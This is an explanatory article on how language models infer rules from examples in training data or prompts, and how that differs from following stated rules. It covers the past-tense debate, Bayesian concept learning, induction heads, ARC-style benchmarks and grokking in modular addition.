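# How language models form rules from examples, and how this differs from following rules they are told

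## What it means for a model to have a rule

A rule pairs a condition with an outcome and covers every case of a kind, including new ones. For example, "to put a regular English verb into the past tense, add -ed" gives the past tense of "jump" and of any regular verb coined tomorrow. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, often behave as if they had such rules. They inflect verbs, add numbers, and decline some requests while granting others, even when the input appears nowhere in the text they learned from. Sometimes a person has told the model the rule. Often the model has instead learned from examples, and then it is much less clear what it has learned. Psychologists and linguists were already debating this question in the 1980s, about far smaller networks, and many of the concepts used to discuss it come from their debate.

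### Language models in brief

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic in which earlier tokens alter the vectors of later ones.

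The model's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine this arithmetic, and a large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good responses. The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model when using it. It changes what the model computes but not its weights.

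### Three routes to a rule

A model can learn the past-tense rule from its training data. The data contains many sentences with words like "walked", "asked" and "jumped", and training adjusts the model's weights until the right endings become probable, even if no sentence mentions grammar. A model can also learn a rule from the prompt. If a user writes "blick, blicked; dorp, dorped; tasp", a capable model will continue with "tasped". *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes this ability, called in-context learning, as learning a new task on the fly from a few examples presented as text. Each pair in the prompt is a demonstration, which shows the wanted answer without stating the rule. A rule learned from examples, in the training data or in the prompt, is an inferred rule.

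The remaining way to give a model a rule is to state it in words or symbols, either in the prompt ("add -ed to each verb") or in training text, such as a grammar book. AI developers also write documents, known as model specs or constitutions, that state rules for how a model should behave and often explain the reasons for them.

Examples leave more open than stated rules do. Griffiths and colleagues imagine a learner who hears that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess what other strings are. One learner guesses "3,4 -> 5", continuing along the number line. Another guesses "3,4 -> 3", assuming that valid strings share characters with the example. Underdetermination means that several different rules fit all the examples given, as they do here. Inductive bias is what leads a learner to favor one of those rules over the others.

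Underdetermination matters because the person who chose the examples usually had one rule in mind, the intended rule. Suppose a teacher demonstrates the spoken past tense with "jumped", "walked" and "kicked". All three end in a t sound, so "add a t sound" fits them, but it fails on "hug", which takes a d sound. "Add a t sound" is a shortcut, a rule that fits the examples because of an incidental feature and fails when that feature changes. Here the feature is the voiceless consonant (one made without vibrating the vocal cords) at the end of each verb. Adding "hugged" and "melted" to the examples would rule out this shortcut. One example from each class is enough for a learner who already sorts verbs into the relevant classes by their final sound. A requirement that the examples suffice to recover the intended rule is called an identifiability condition.

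### Four senses of knowing a rule

English speakers can recite the spelling rule "i before e except after c", but they can use a rule of grammar without being able to state it. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, by Rumelhart and McClelland, starts from this contrast. For language models, it helps to distinguish four senses of "knowing a rule": reciting it, acting in accord with it, having a mechanism that applies it, and grasping the principle that explains it. A principle is a more general rule or value from which several narrower rules follow.

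A system can match English usage, have a mechanism that applies a rule, or state the rule, each without the other two. A system that is only a long list of verbs with their past tenses returns "jumped" for "jump" and "went" for "go". It matches English on every verb listed but returns nothing for the invented verb "rick". A one-line program that appends "ed" to any input has a mechanism, which produces "ricked" but also "goed". Neither system can state a rule. A third system might print "add -ed" whenever someone asks about the past tense, but produce gibberish when asked for the past tense of "jump".

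The English past tense shows the difference between a rule and the principle behind it. In *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince trace the endings of "jumped", "hugged" and "melted" to a single ending, d, and two general adjustments. The ending loses its voicing after a voiceless consonant, and a vowel separates consonants that are too much alike. The same adjustments, applied to a different ending, produce the plurals "cats", "dogs" and "horses". A learner who has learned the three past-tense endings as separate facts has the rule but not the principle, and those facts won't help with plurals. Conversely, a phonetician who has never studied English could understand how voicing spreads between consonants without knowing that English marks the past tense at all.

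On Pinker and Prince's account, a specific entry such as "went" blocks the general rule that adds "-ed". A speaker who says "went" may therefore have a fully working mechanism for adding "-ed", so a departure from the pattern does not by itself show that the mechanism is missing.

Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, points out that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can make explicit judgments about grammar. Similarly, base models, which have had only pretraining, assign probabilities that distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, yet they appear unable to say which are which when asked. Newer chat models do better when asked. Skeptics had used a contrived question about the grammar of an invented word against earlier models. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, put that question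 to the latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude and judged the answers linguistically excellent. They also warn that a model may answer explicit questions about language using an entirely different system from the one that produces its ordinary text. If so, a good answer about a rule is weak evidence about how the model produces its own sentences. A model's statement, in words, of the rule it is using is a verbalization, and whether it is accurate is a separate question from whether the model behaves well.

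### Rules and stored examples

Behavior is rule-like if it fits a rule, but it is rule-based only if a mechanism that applies the rule produced it. The main alternative explanation for rule-like behavior is exemplar-based (also called analogical or case-based) generalization, in which the learner decides a new case by its similarity to stored cases.

A rule-based system and an exemplar-based system both form the past tense of "rick" by adding "-ed". The rule-based system does so because it has no special entry for the verb. The exemplar-based system does so because the similar verbs in its memory, "kick", "pick" and "lick", take "-ed". The two systems agree on most regular verbs, because a typical regular verb resembles other regular verbs. High accuracy on such verbs therefore doesn't show which system produced the answers.

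In the best-known test of rule knowledge, published in 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko gave children invented words and asked for their plurals and past tenses. She reasoned that a child who says "witches" may have memorized it, but a child who says "gutches" must have a rule. An invented word is an extreme kind of held-out case, meaning a case kept out of training or the prompt so that it can be used as a test. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) used the same method to test language models on invented nouns in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. Success rules out memory of that particular word, but not analogy with similar words. To tell a rule from analogy, an experimenter needs cases where they predict different answers, such as the past tense of the invented verb "cring". A strict rule adds "-ed", while analogy with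 "sing" and "cling" favors "crang" or "crung".

### The past-tense debate

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that learned English past tenses with no rule written into it. One set of units encoded the sounds of a verb's root, another the sounds of its past tense, and an adjustable connection ran from every input unit to every output unit. Each output unit *i* added up the weights from the active inputs and came on with a probability that rose with the total:

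$$\text{net}_i=\sum_j a_j w_{ij}, \qquad P(a_i=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{net}_i-\theta_i)/T}}$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if input unit *j* is on and 0 otherwise, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection, $\theta_i$ is a threshold, and $T$ controls how random the unit's output is. When an output unit was off but should have been on, the learning procedure raised the weights from the active inputs a little and lowered the threshold. For the opposite error, it did the reverse.

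Rumelhart and McClelland show how a network can come to follow a rule, using a toy example with eight input and eight output units. The units form three groups (1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 and 8), and each input pattern turns on one unit from each group. The output keeps the first two choices and swaps 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. They call this the rule of 78 and include one exception, 1-4-7, which stays the same. They first trained the network on the exception and one regular pair, and it learned both fairly well as unrelated associations. They then trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds, it had learned the regular swap but had begun to get the exception wrong. After 500 rounds, it got nearly everything right. Children similarly say "came", then "comed", and finally "came" again. In the trained network, input unit 7 excites output unit 8 and inhibits output unit 7, while extra weights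 from input units 1 and 4 override this for the exception. The rule is not written anywhere in the network. Rumelhart and McClelland compare this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another.

Rumelhart and McClelland tested the full network on 86 verbs that were not in its training data, 72 of them regular. For 48 of the regular verbs, only the correct form reached the threshold that counted as a response. For 12 more, a wrong form reached it too, as when "mail" produced both "mailed" and "membled". Six verbs, including "jump", got no clear answer. Rumelhart and McClelland stressed that the correct form was present for 60 of the 66 verbs that got any answer, while Pinker and Prince, replying in 1988, counted 24 failures out of 72. Both counts are right, but they differ because Pinker and Prince treated verbs with two answers or none as failures. Rumelhart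 and McClelland could add that Berko's young children gave the regular past tense for invented verbs only 51 percent of the time, though an adult speaker does not hesitate over "jumped".

Pinker and Prince attributed such failures to the network's lack of a variable. The English rule adds an ending to a *stem*, a variable that any verb can fill, whatever its sounds. The network relied on links between particular sounds, so a verb with unfamiliar sounds could produce no output. Pinker and Prince proposed replacing it with two mechanisms, a rule that generates the regular forms and a memory that holds the irregular ones. *Are we there yet?* (2019), a later study of the same problem, calls this the dual-route view and notes that it allows memorized verbs to occasionally influence new ones by analogy.

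Pinker and Prince's best evidence concerns words that sound alike. "Ring" gives "rang" and "wring" gives "wrung", but a network that receives only sounds gets the same input for both. Baseball commentators say that a batter "flied out", never "flew out", because this verb comes from the noun "fly", and verbs made from nouns take the regular ending even when they sound like irregular ones. These examples are decisive against the 1986 design but weaker evidence against neural networks in general, since another network could receive information about word identity and meaning as well as sound. Pinker and Prince wrote in a later letter that they had never claimed such networks could not learn the rule in principle; they were asking how people do it.

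Rumelhart and McClelland did not think their network was simply an exemplar store. Its memories are superimposed on the same weights, so similar verbs blend and reinforce one another, and they thought neither "one large rule" nor "a set of rote associations" described it well. This in-between status has made the dispute hard to settle. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson set out opposing predictions. The two-mechanism account implies that children acquire the regular ending suddenly, that it applies uniformly whatever a verb sounds like or means, and that damage can disrupt the rule system separately, while the single-network account implies the opposite on each point. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) trained newer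 networks, of a type developed for machine translation, and concluded that their performance invalidated many of the 1988 criticisms, but they deliberately did not address whether the networks used rules.

### Do neural networks need symbols?

The disagreement about the past tense reflects a larger one about symbols, which are discrete units such as "stem" that a system can combine and operate on regardless of their content. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the two most prominent positions. Eliminativists hold that symbolic rules are at best a rough description of what a network does, and that theories of the mind can drop them. Implementationalists hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only if its internal workings implement one.

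McCoy and colleagues favor an intermediate position, limitivism, which holds that networks approach a symbol system without fully becoming one. They base this on structure they found inside seven language models that closely but imperfectly matches a symbolic description. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, reaches a similar view from how artificial neurons work. A typical neuron responds in a graded way to weak input and almost like an on/off switch to strong input, so one network can treat grammar as nearly discrete and word meaning as fuzzy.

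Other researchers have not moved toward a middle position. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, argue that the case for a symbolic language of thought in human and animal minds has grown stronger over half a century. Futrell and Mahowald quote Bolhuis and colleagues, who call language models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and learn from strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald answer that this conclusion doesn't follow, because children also hear a stream of sound without a diagram of its grammar, and a probabilistic system can still represent hierarchical structure. Their answer seems right, but it shows only that a model could have learned such structure.

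Griffiths and colleagues approach the dispute using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between two questions. The first is what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution looks like. The second is what process the system uses to reach its answers. They argue that symbolic rules remain good answers to the first question, partly because language models are trained on text, code and mathematics that symbolic systems generated. On the second question, they think the old evidence no longer favors symbols. Producing new sentences, recombining familiar parts and learning from a few examples used to count as signs of a symbolic mind, but neural networks now do all three. Anyone who wants to show that a model or a person works by applying symbolic rules will need tasks that better distinguish rule use from other processes, or will need to examine the mechanism directly.

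## Inferring a rule from examples in the prompt

When a model infers a rule from examples in its prompt, candidate rules gain or lose weight according to how well they fit the examples, and the model's answer reflects the rules that remain plausible. Cognitive scientists worked out the mathematics of this weighing for human learners, and they often illustrate it with a guessing task called the number game.

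### Weighing candidate rules

In the number game, a player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden set, and judges how likely other numbers are to belong to it. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) reports that people who see 2, 8, 16 and 64 rate the other powers of two as almost certain members, other even numbers such as 24 as possible members, and odd numbers such as 23 as very unlikely members.

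The Bayesian account treats these judgments as the result of weighing rules against each other. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula:

$$P(h \mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(X\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here *h* is a candidate rule and *X* is the set of examples. The prior, $P(h)$, is how plausible the rule is before seeing any examples. The likelihood, $P(X\mid h)$, is how probable the examples would be if *h* were the true rule. Multiplying the two and dividing by the sum of these products over all candidate rules gives the posterior, $P(h\mid X)$, which is how plausible the rule is given the examples.

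To get the likelihood, we assume that someone drew each example at random from the numbers that satisfy the rule. A rule with $|h|$ members then gives each member a chance of $1/|h|$, and *n* examples have probability $(1/|h|)^n$, or zero if any of them breaks the rule. Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even numbers and, leaving out 1 itself, six powers of two. Both rules fit 2, 8, 16 and 64, but the likelihood is $(50/6)^4$, or about 4,800, times higher under "powers of two". This preference for the narrower rule is called the size principle. If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a strange coincidence for four random draws all to be powers of two. The principle depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone had picked four numbers without regard to the rule and then checked that they satisfied it, every rule that fits would have the same likelihood.

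The size principle favors "powers of two except 32" over "powers of two". Both rules fit the examples, but the first has five members instead of six, so its likelihood is higher by a factor of $(6/5)^4$, or about 2. Only the prior can exclude it, because people find such a rule absurd before they see any numbers. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes a model of the game that includes this rule and "powers of 2 plus 37" as examples of "unnatural" concepts.

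The table shows the weighing for only these three candidates, with prior weights made up for illustration. The weights make "even numbers" ten times as plausible as "powers of two" at the start, and the version with the exception a thousand times less plausible.

| Candidate rule | Members | Prior weight | Posterior after 16 alone | Posterior after 2, 8, 16, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 10 | 54.5% | 0.2% |
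| Powers of two | 6 | 1 | 45.4% | 99.6% |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.05% | 0.2% |

The learner judges a new number by adding up the posterior probabilities of the rules that include it. After the single example 16, the number 24 has a 54.5 percent chance of belonging. After all four examples, its chance is 0.2 percent, while 32 has a chance of 99.8 percent. The learner therefore doesn't have to commit to one rule, and its answer keeps some uncertainty, as people's ratings do. Enough evidence can also outweigh the prior. If 32 never appeared, "powers of two except 32" would become more probable than "powers of two" after 38 draws.

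### How closely models match the ideal

The formula describes the ideal answer, not the process that produces it. A language model's prior is whatever inductive bias it acquired in pretraining, and researchers can measure whether its answers match the formula.

The results are mixed. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested models for the size principle in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*. Models became more sensitive to it when a prompting method restricted the set of candidates, as the Bayesian model's list does. With this method, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, matched people almost perfectly in the number game.

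Models do worse when they have to put a number on their uncertainty. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model write thousands of short scenarios, such as a tournament with a few known results, and turn each into a program that calculates a posterior. They then asked other models questions such as how strong a player is on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, concentrated its probability on multiples of ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger commercial model, had a larger average error than Llama. Fine-tuning small models on the calculated posteriors cut their errors substantially, even on scenarios whose structure wasn't in the training data. The posteriors depend on the assumptions in the model-written programs, so a model that disagrees with them isn't always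 wrong, though favoring round numbers is hard to justify under any assumptions.

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compares language models directly with human learners. It reuses a 2016 experiment in which people learned what makes an object "wudsy". Participants saw small sets of objects that varied in size, color and shape, guessed which were wudsy, and then saw the correct labels before the next set. The experiment used 112 hidden rules. Some combined features with "and", "or" and "not", such as "blue or small". Others depended on the rest of the set, such as "the same shape as a yellow object". Loo and colleagues described the objects in words and gave language models the same sequence of sets and labels.

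Over the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 labeled 98.7 percent correctly for the feature rules, compared with 93.2 percent for people. For the rules that compare objects, GPT-4 scored 73.7 percent and people scored 79.2 percent. The much smaller Gemma-7B came closer to people, at 78.4 percent. These models are from 2023 and 2024.

Loo and colleagues then had GPT-4 write down its rule along with its labels. For the feature rules, the labels agreed with the written rule 96.3 percent of the time. But the final written rule was equivalent to the true one in 44.1 percent of cases, compared with 82.4 percent for a Bayesian model with built-in logical operators. For the rules that compare objects, GPT-4 never found the true rule. When the true rule was "circle or blue, but not both", it proposed circles that were large and green or medium and yellow, which fit 71 percent of the labels it had seen.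 Many of its rules were lists of this kind, made up of features from earlier positive examples. Such lists seem to fall between a rule and a store of exemplars. The human participants may have been doing something similar, but no usable record exists of the rules they had in mind.

### What happens inside the network

Behavior alone doesn't show how a model gets from examples to an answer. The best-understood mechanism is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in large language models in 2022. It relies on attention heads, components that let the vector at one position in a text take in information from the vectors at earlier positions.

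*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explains the induction head as a two-layer circuit. Suppose "Mira Voss" appears in a text, and "Mira" appears again later. In the earlier layer, an attention head copies information about each word into the vector of the word after it, so the vector for "Voss" records that "Mira" came before. When "Mira" reappears, a head in the later layer attends to positions that carry that record, in this case "Voss", and raises the probability of "Voss" as the next word. If "Mira" has been followed by different words, the circuit averages over them. The circuit needs no prior knowledge of Mira, because everything it uses is in the prompt.

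Gibson and colleagues wanted to know when a network builds such a circuit and when it does something else. They trained small two-layer transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict the next symbol in sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of *K* random processes, each with its own fixed probabilities for which symbol follows which.

When the training data contained many processes, the network developed an induction head, which estimated how often each symbol had followed the current one in the sequence so far. This worked even for processes the network had never met. When there were few processes, the network memorized them all in its weights and used the sequence only to recognize which process had produced it. It averaged the evidence from all neighboring pairs of symbols into a single "task vector", which later layers used to look up the right probabilities.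 When Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence of process B and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence of process A, the network predicted as if it were reading B. In their setup, the switch from memorizing to the general method happened at about 94 processes. Somewhat above that number, networks learned the general method first, then gradually shifted to memorizing with more training.

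The two mechanisms fit the Bayesian account well. A memorizing network has a fixed list of *K* candidates, and Gibson and colleagues found that its task vector roughly encodes the posterior probability of each candidate given the sequence. The network needs fewer examples than the general method, but it fails when the process that generated the sequence is not on its list. Both mechanisms count as in-context learning, so a model that succeeds after two examples may have recognized a familiar task rather than worked out a new rule.

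Researchers have found function vectors, which are similar to task vectors, in full-sized language models. A function vector is taken from a model's activity on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the plural of a noun. Adding it to the model's activity on a prompt with no examples makes the model carry out the task. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used function vectors to study abstract rules in three families of models. One such rule is that the third item repeats the first, as in "la ti la, bo ke bo". Wessel traced a circuit with three stages. Abstraction replaces the items with roles, such as "first item". Induction predicts which role comes next, and retrieval finds the item that fills it.

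The circuit was already working weakly when accuracy was still low. Going from one example to ten increased the contribution of individual attention heads by up to eight times. When Wessel transplanted activity between runs with different numbers of examples, accuracy rose from 1 to 56 percent on prompts with no examples and from 17 to 88 percent on prompts with one. Injecting a function vector into a prompt without examples raised accuracy to as much as 86 percent if the retrieval stage was intact. This evidence suggests that pretraining builds the machinery for following an abstract rule, and the examples in the prompt only supply its input.

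A model can pick up the structure of its prompt and still fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and gave models a list of the words along a long walk across it. After enough steps, the models' internal vectors for the words were arranged like the grid, with neighboring words close together. The prompt then gave examples of a rule on the grid, such as "move two squares down", and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. Four open models with up to 27 billion weights mostly failed, with accuracy reaching only about 40 percent in the easiest grid settings.

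Part of the problem was that the grid structure was weaker in the vectors of the same words once they appeared in the examples of the rule. When Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, accuracy rose substantially, past 75 percent for some models on the smaller grid. So the models had a map of the grid and could often infer the rule when given the coordinates, but they could not use their own map to infer it.

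### Writing hypotheses down

In the experiments on circuits, the model goes straight from examples to answer, and any weighing of possible rules is not written out. A model can also write out a candidate rule, test it on the examples, and revise it if an example doesn't fit, all before answering. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering, can do this without special prompting.

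Before such models were common, researchers built the loop by hand. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, asked GPT-4 to propose rules for a set of examples and ran each rule through a separate program that applied it exactly. They picked the rule that fit the most examples and showed GPT-4 the examples it didn't fit, so that GPT-4 could revise the rule. For instance, "select the smallest item" might fit the first two examples of an operation on lists, until a further example shows that the rule is "select the first item".

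The loop ran for at most three rounds, with up to five candidate rules in each. On a test with an invented command language, GPT-4 completely solved none of the tasks when it answered directly and 85 percent with the full loop. On list operations, the share rose from 39.6 to 61.2 percent. On small grid puzzles, it hardly rose, from 13.8 to 14.6 percent.

When Qiu and colleagues removed the separate program and had GPT-4 apply its own rules, the share of command-language tasks it solved completely fell from over 80 percent to almost zero. GPT-4 proposed rules well but applied them poorly. A wrong answer from a model of that period therefore doesn't show that it had failed to find the rule.

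Written reasoning helps less when the structure is hard to put into words. Lepori and colleagues also gave their hidden-map task to Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, reasoning models from 2025. These did much better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models that were also tested with the coordinates provided were close to perfect. Most of their errors therefore came from failing to work out or use the map, rather than from applying the rule, which had been GPT-4's weak point.

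### Tests in which the examples settle the rule

When the examples fit more than one rule, a wrong answer may only mean that the model chose a rule other than the intended one. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (June 2026) designed HERO'S JOURNEY, a set of text adventures, to remove this ambiguity. In a typical task, a warrior must defeat a guardian, and the right weapon depends on the guardian's class and role in a way the prompt doesn't state. The model reads accounts of earlier adventures, along with a few irrelevant ones, and then has to travel, buy a weapon and fight a guardian whose combination of class and role is new.

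The rules take four forms:

| Form | How class and role determine the weapon | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Each contributes to the size | Ranger (2) and berserker (1) need size 3 |
| Compositional | Class sets the size, role sets the color | Ranger and berserker need a colossal grey weapon |
| Conditional | Class decides whether role sets the size or the color | With a chirurgeon, a ranger needs great and crimson, a captain long and silver |
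| Override | Class sets the size, unless the role is a special one | Any chirurgeon needs a great weapon |

Four tasks apply these forms to the choice of weapon, and another four apply them to the procedure. In the procedure tasks, the hidden rule determines an extra step, such as performing a ritual or drinking a potion, and whether it comes before or after the purchase.

Each task has an identifiability condition. Suppose the accounts show only that a ranger-prophet needs a large red weapon and a captain-chirurgeon needs a short purple one. Then "large" might come from the ranger or from the prophet, and there is no way to tell which from the accounts. The condition for the compositional form therefore requires every class and every role to appear, in pairs that overlap enough to separate the effect of class from the effect of role.

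Zheng and colleagues also wanted to distinguish finding the rule from trying every weapon in turn. If exhaustive search would need *n* attempts and the model succeeds on attempt *t*, its efficiency is

$$\frac{n/t-1}{n-1}$$

With five possible weapons, a model gets an efficiency score of 1 if it succeeds on the first attempt, 0.375 on the second, and 0 on the fifth. The main measure multiplies this score by the share of tasks solved. A separate score measures how well the model states the rule in words.

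People outscored the strongest model by 13 points out of 100 on efficient success and by 30 points on verbalization. Their lead in efficient success comes entirely from the four procedural tasks. In the published scores, people averaged 0.60 on those tasks, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 0.30. On the four weapon tasks, the model scored slightly higher than people, at 0.71 against 0.68.

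The comparison between people and models has limits. Only seven people took part, and they lost points by mistyping names and walking to the wrong place. The six models were small or mid-sized: Qwen3.5-27B, Olmo3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-4-Maverick, Gemini-3.1-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. None was among the strongest of 2026. Zheng and colleagues also capped output at 512 tokens, which left the models little room to write out and test hypotheses.

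A follow-up experiment shows more about what the models were doing. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B between zero and twice the number of accounts needed to identify the rule. On several tasks, performance rose until the models had just enough accounts and then leveled off, as expected if they were inferring the rule, since more accounts don't help once the rule is identified. On the conditional weapon task, however, performance peaked while the accounts were still incomplete and tracked the success rate of picking a weapon that had already appeared in them, so the models were probably copying.

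Applying one rule many times is a further test of whether a model has it. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out what turns each input grid into its output grid. In November 2026 Mondorf and colleagues published ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 such puzzles, 100 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "count". Each puzzle gives three examples and then ten test inputs, where earlier collections had about three. The team checked by hand that the examples settled the rule. (Other researchers have graded the rules that models write for ConceptARC puzzles, which is a different question from whether the output grid is right.)

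The best of the eight open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 percent of the test inputs right. It solved at least one of the ten inputs in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent. If it had always solved either all ten inputs or none, it would have solved all ten in about 63 percent of puzzles. If its errors had been spread at random across all puzzles, it would have solved all ten in about 1 percent. The actual figure lies between the two, which suggests that the model often had a rule that was nearly right, or had the right rule and made mistakes applying it. It did best on spatial concepts, with 83 percent on "center", and worst on counting, with 33 percent.

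Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the model's internal vectors just after it had read the third example. They picked a puzzle at random, then one with the same operation (such as recoloring, removing or moving objects) and one with a different operation, and checked which of the two had a vector closer to the first puzzle's. In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles grouped mainly by grid layout. In a later layer, the puzzle with the same operation was closer 73.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The figure was still 71.6 percent when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. Puzzles grouped less strongly by their official concepts. So the model represents something general about what a puzzle requires, across puzzles with quite different rules. Nobody has yet altered these vectors to see whether the answers change, so it is unclear whether the model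 uses this grouping to solve puzzles.

### The strongest models of late 2026

The strongest commercial models are far ahead of the ones in these experiments. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to Chollet's original puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved every one of its tasks, with no training, and the top entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with interactive games that come without instructions, so that a player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists these scores for November 2026:

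| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.8% | 97.7% |

Small open models are well behind. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model the same size as the one that came first on ConceptARC-100, scored 42.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in August. But systems built for the task have caught up quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of this year's competition scored 91.25 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

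Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on what a model can keep from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, scored 62.7 percent when it could keep only the notes it wrote, and 99.9 percent when the setup also preserved its hidden reasoning. GPT-6.2's perfect score also came from the second setup, according to Faisal. Astra found nearly all the rules when its earlier reasoning stayed available, so its lower score probably reflects a limit of memory more than of inference.

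With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra also learned from little experience. It completed 96 percent of the levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them. It kept notes on the rules of each game, the position of every object and its plan, in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote programs that modeled the game. One, for a maze with moving guards, compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Qiu and colleagues had to build that kind of check around GPT-4 themselves in 2023.

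## How training builds a rule into the weights

What a model learns in training applies to every later input, whereas a rule it infers from a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt. Training builds a rule through small changes to the weights, without writing the rule down at any step. For each batch of examples, the training algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would make the correct answers more probable, then adjusts the weight slightly in that direction.

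A change to the weights may help with one example or with many. When it helps with many, the corrections from those examples add up, which is how thousands of separate corrections can produce one computation. But a network can also reduce its errors by memorizing each answer, and it often does this first. Researchers have followed the whole process in small networks that learn a kind of arithmetic.

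### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo a prime number works like addition on a clock face. Modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 5 + 4 gives 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the rest were held out for testing.

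The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the held-out pairs. Its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Alethea Power and colleagues, who discovered this kind of delayed generalization, named it grokking.

Stored answers can't explain success on new pairs, so Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart. They found that it gives each number an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and checks which answer has the matching angle:

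1. It represents the number *a* by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and *b* in the same way. Here $w=2\pi k/113$, and the whole number *k*, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. It multiplies these values together to get the angle of the sum, using identities such as $\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$.
3. It compares that angle with the angle of every possible answer *c*, and adds up the results for several frequencies:

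$$\text{score}(c)\approx\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The $\alpha_k$ are positive numbers that give each frequency its weight. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, that happens only when *c* is the right answer. The table works through 5 + 4 modulo 7, with equal weights:

| Answer *c* | Score with *k* = 1 | With *k* = 1 and 2 | With *k* = 1, 2 and 3 |
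|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

A single frequency gives the correct answer the highest score, but some wrong answers score almost as high. Adding frequencies widens the gap, because the waves all peak together only at the correct answer. This matters more modulo 113, where a single frequency always gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The trained network relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

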